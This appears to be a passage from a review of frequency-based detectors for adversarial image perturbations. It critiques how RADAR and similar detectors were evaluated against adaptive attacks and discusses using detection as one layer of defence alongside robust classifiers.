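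One of the two adaptive attacks also generated the training examples, so the test partly measures resistance to an attack the detector was trained on. For ImageNet, Lapid and colleagues used only 50 of the 1,000 classes because training required so much computation. They found that detection generally improved as they raised the perturbation limit, which suggests that the attack may have been too weak, as in SID's own tests. A weak attack could also explain the attacker's lack of progress during the search, which they interpret as evidence of robustness.

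Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for caution about RADAR's results. In RADAR's tests on CIFAR-10, one classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.21%, and no attack got past its detector at a limit of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the errors as Tramèr does gives an accuracy of at least 89%, which implies an equally accurate classifier at 8/255. That limit is unusually well studied. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust classifiers for it on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with standardised attacks, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lists several of them with accuracies of 63% to 66% under attack. If RADAR's results hold against every possible attack, they imply a classifier more than 20 points better than these. It is more plausible that a stronger attack would succeed more often.

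Adversarial training is still useful for detectors, since RADAR clearly improved on detectors trained without it. But it wouldn't make a wavelet detector respond to changes in bands it ignores, because training can only change how the detector uses the coefficients it receives.

More recent detectors have at least been tested against informed attackers. *A Few Large Shifts* distinguishes attackers with limited knowledge from those who know both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and detector at once, because adaptive attacks have often bypassed detectors that previously seemed reliable.

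### Detection as one layer

A more modest use of frequency-based detectors, alongside other defences, is to catch attackers who don't know the detectors are there. Some of these attackers may also lack access to the classifier and rely on perturbations made for another network. The evidence for this use is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on universal perturbations made for VGG-16 and tested it on those made for two other networks, where its accuracy on the face collections was between 93.8% and 99.9%. FAD, however, missed nearly all the weakest perturbations made for GoogLeNet, so a detector that works against attacks on one network won't necessarily work against attacks made for another.

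Frequency-based detectors can also miss attacks from methods they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM attacks on MNIST and tested it on other attacks. It detected nearly all images from BIM and PGD, which are closely related to FGSM, but only 77% of those from two less similar methods. The detector could still be useful as an extra layer of defense that stops many attacks, provided its false alarms do less harm than those attacks would.

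Combining a detector with a robust classifier can limit what an informed attacker gains by avoiding the detector, as Adversarial Spectrum Defense did with low-contrast patches. Without a second defence like this, protection depends on attackers not knowing about the detector. The defender may not notice when attackers learn about it, because an attack that avoids the frequency bands it monitors raises no alarm.
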